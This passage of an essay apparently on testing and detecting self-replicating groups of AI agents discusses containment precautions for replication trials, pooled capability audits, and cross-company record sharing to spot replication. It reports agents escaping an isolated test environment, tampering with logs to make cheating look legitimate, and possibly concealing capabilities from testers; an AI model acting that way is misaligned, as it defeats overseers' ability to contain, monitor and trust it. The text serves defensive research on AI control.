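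This problem affects passes much more than failures, because one successful replication is enough to show that a group can replicate under those conditions. Reid and colleagues note that showing a capability is absent would require exhaustive testing against an agent that may be trying to conceal it.

### The danger of running a trial

A replication trial asks agents to do what the testers want to prevent, and a sealed network may not contain them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't swarm and escape their testing environments. Researchers it cites say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

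Several precautions would make a trial safer. The network can hold its own copies of any software the agents need, so it doesn't have to connect to a service with internet access. Before the trial, people can play the part of the agents and try to break out, which Reid and colleagues call containment testing. Hard limits on the number of agents and their total computing should be outside the agents' reach. Logs and scores should be too, since Wijk and colleagues found that the July agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate.

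Testers could also replace the weights with a file of the same size that contains no working model. Once the group installed the file correctly, the testers' software would connect the new agent to a model that the testers run and can switch off. A group that escaped would then have to find another model before it could run independently. This precaution makes the trial less realistic only at the final step, starting the model, which single agents have already shown they can do.

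Testing an open-weight model adds little danger, because anyone can already download it and try the same thing. Testing an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is much riskier, particularly without its usual safeguards. Developers should keep records of successful trials out of their training data, so that later models don't learn from them.

Given these risks, developers should do a pooled audit first and run a full trial only if its result could change a decision. If the audit shows a role that no agent can fill, a full trial is likely to add little. If it shows that the agents can fill every role, a developer could restrict their access immediately instead of waiting for a group to replicate. The strongest reason for a full trial is doubt about whether the agents can work together, but testers can study much of that question with the harmless version of the project.

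### Groups that no company can assemble

A group might combine agents from several developers, and the results for one combination may not apply to another. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) provides some evidence of this from a different setting, 33,924 games in which agents had to fund a shared goal. The games covered seven populations of models and five sets of rules, and the rule that was safest for one population could be the least safe for another. Some results did carry over. For example, one rule was never clearly the safest for any population in any of the 228 situations tested. Testers might also find weaknesses that many groups of agents share, but they shouldn't assume that if one group passes, the others will too.

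Reid and colleagues use the term "joint evaluation gap" for the lack of a way to test agents from different organisations together. They suggest that organisations sharing a platform could require joint tests in a common environment. A company without such an arrangement can build plausible partner agents itself, for example from copies of its own agent, but these may behave quite differently from the real ones.

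An independent tester could assemble many mixed groups of public models without the developers' help, by downloading open weights and paying for access to commercial models. It would still lack unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards and the internal permissions that a company gives its own agents.

A pooled audit could cover some of these without anyone sharing a model. Each developer would run the same four role tests on its own agents and give the scores to a government institute, which could combine them and tell developers which roles to restrict. Twenty models would produce 80 scores. This would work only if developers tested under the same conditions and reported honestly, so the institute would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

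### What service providers could see together

Companies whose services a replicating group would use have some of the evidence that laboratory trials lack, but each company may see only an ordinary event.

| Company | What it might see |
|---|---|
| Payment company | A new account receives income and pays a hosting company |
| Cloud company | A new customer rents a powerful processor |
| Model-hosting platform | A rented machine downloads a large model |
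| Freelance market | A new account starts accepting work |

Together, the records could show that one account's income paid for a server, that the server downloaded a model, and that a new freelance account soon began working from the same server. Many small AI companies also do all of this. It would be a stronger sign of replication if income from the new account then paid for another server and the sequence repeated.

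Combining records could also reduce false alarms. Suppose that a cloud company, a payment company and a model-hosting platform share ten million customers, and each flags 1% of them, which gives it 100,000 accounts to investigate. If the flags were unrelated, only about ten accounts would have all three flags. The real number would be much higher, because people who rent processors often download models too, but it could still be small enough to investigate.

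The July attack shows how scattered the evidence can be. It affected Hugging Face, Modal and, according to Axios, a user's account at another, unnamed service. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until four days after the public disclosure.

Banks already share information about fraud, which is a similar problem. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks detected fraud better by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. Cloud, payment and model-hosting companies could try the same approach, but nobody has the job of organising it. It would miss groups that steal their servers, already have the weights or accept only cryptocurrency.

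A group trial would be a good way to find out whether sharing records is worthwhile. Testers could add the records of many ordinary customers to those the simulated companies produce. Analysts could then look for the replicating group, first in one company's records and then in all the companies' records. If they couldn't find it even with every record, real companies would have little reason to expect better results from sharing theirs.
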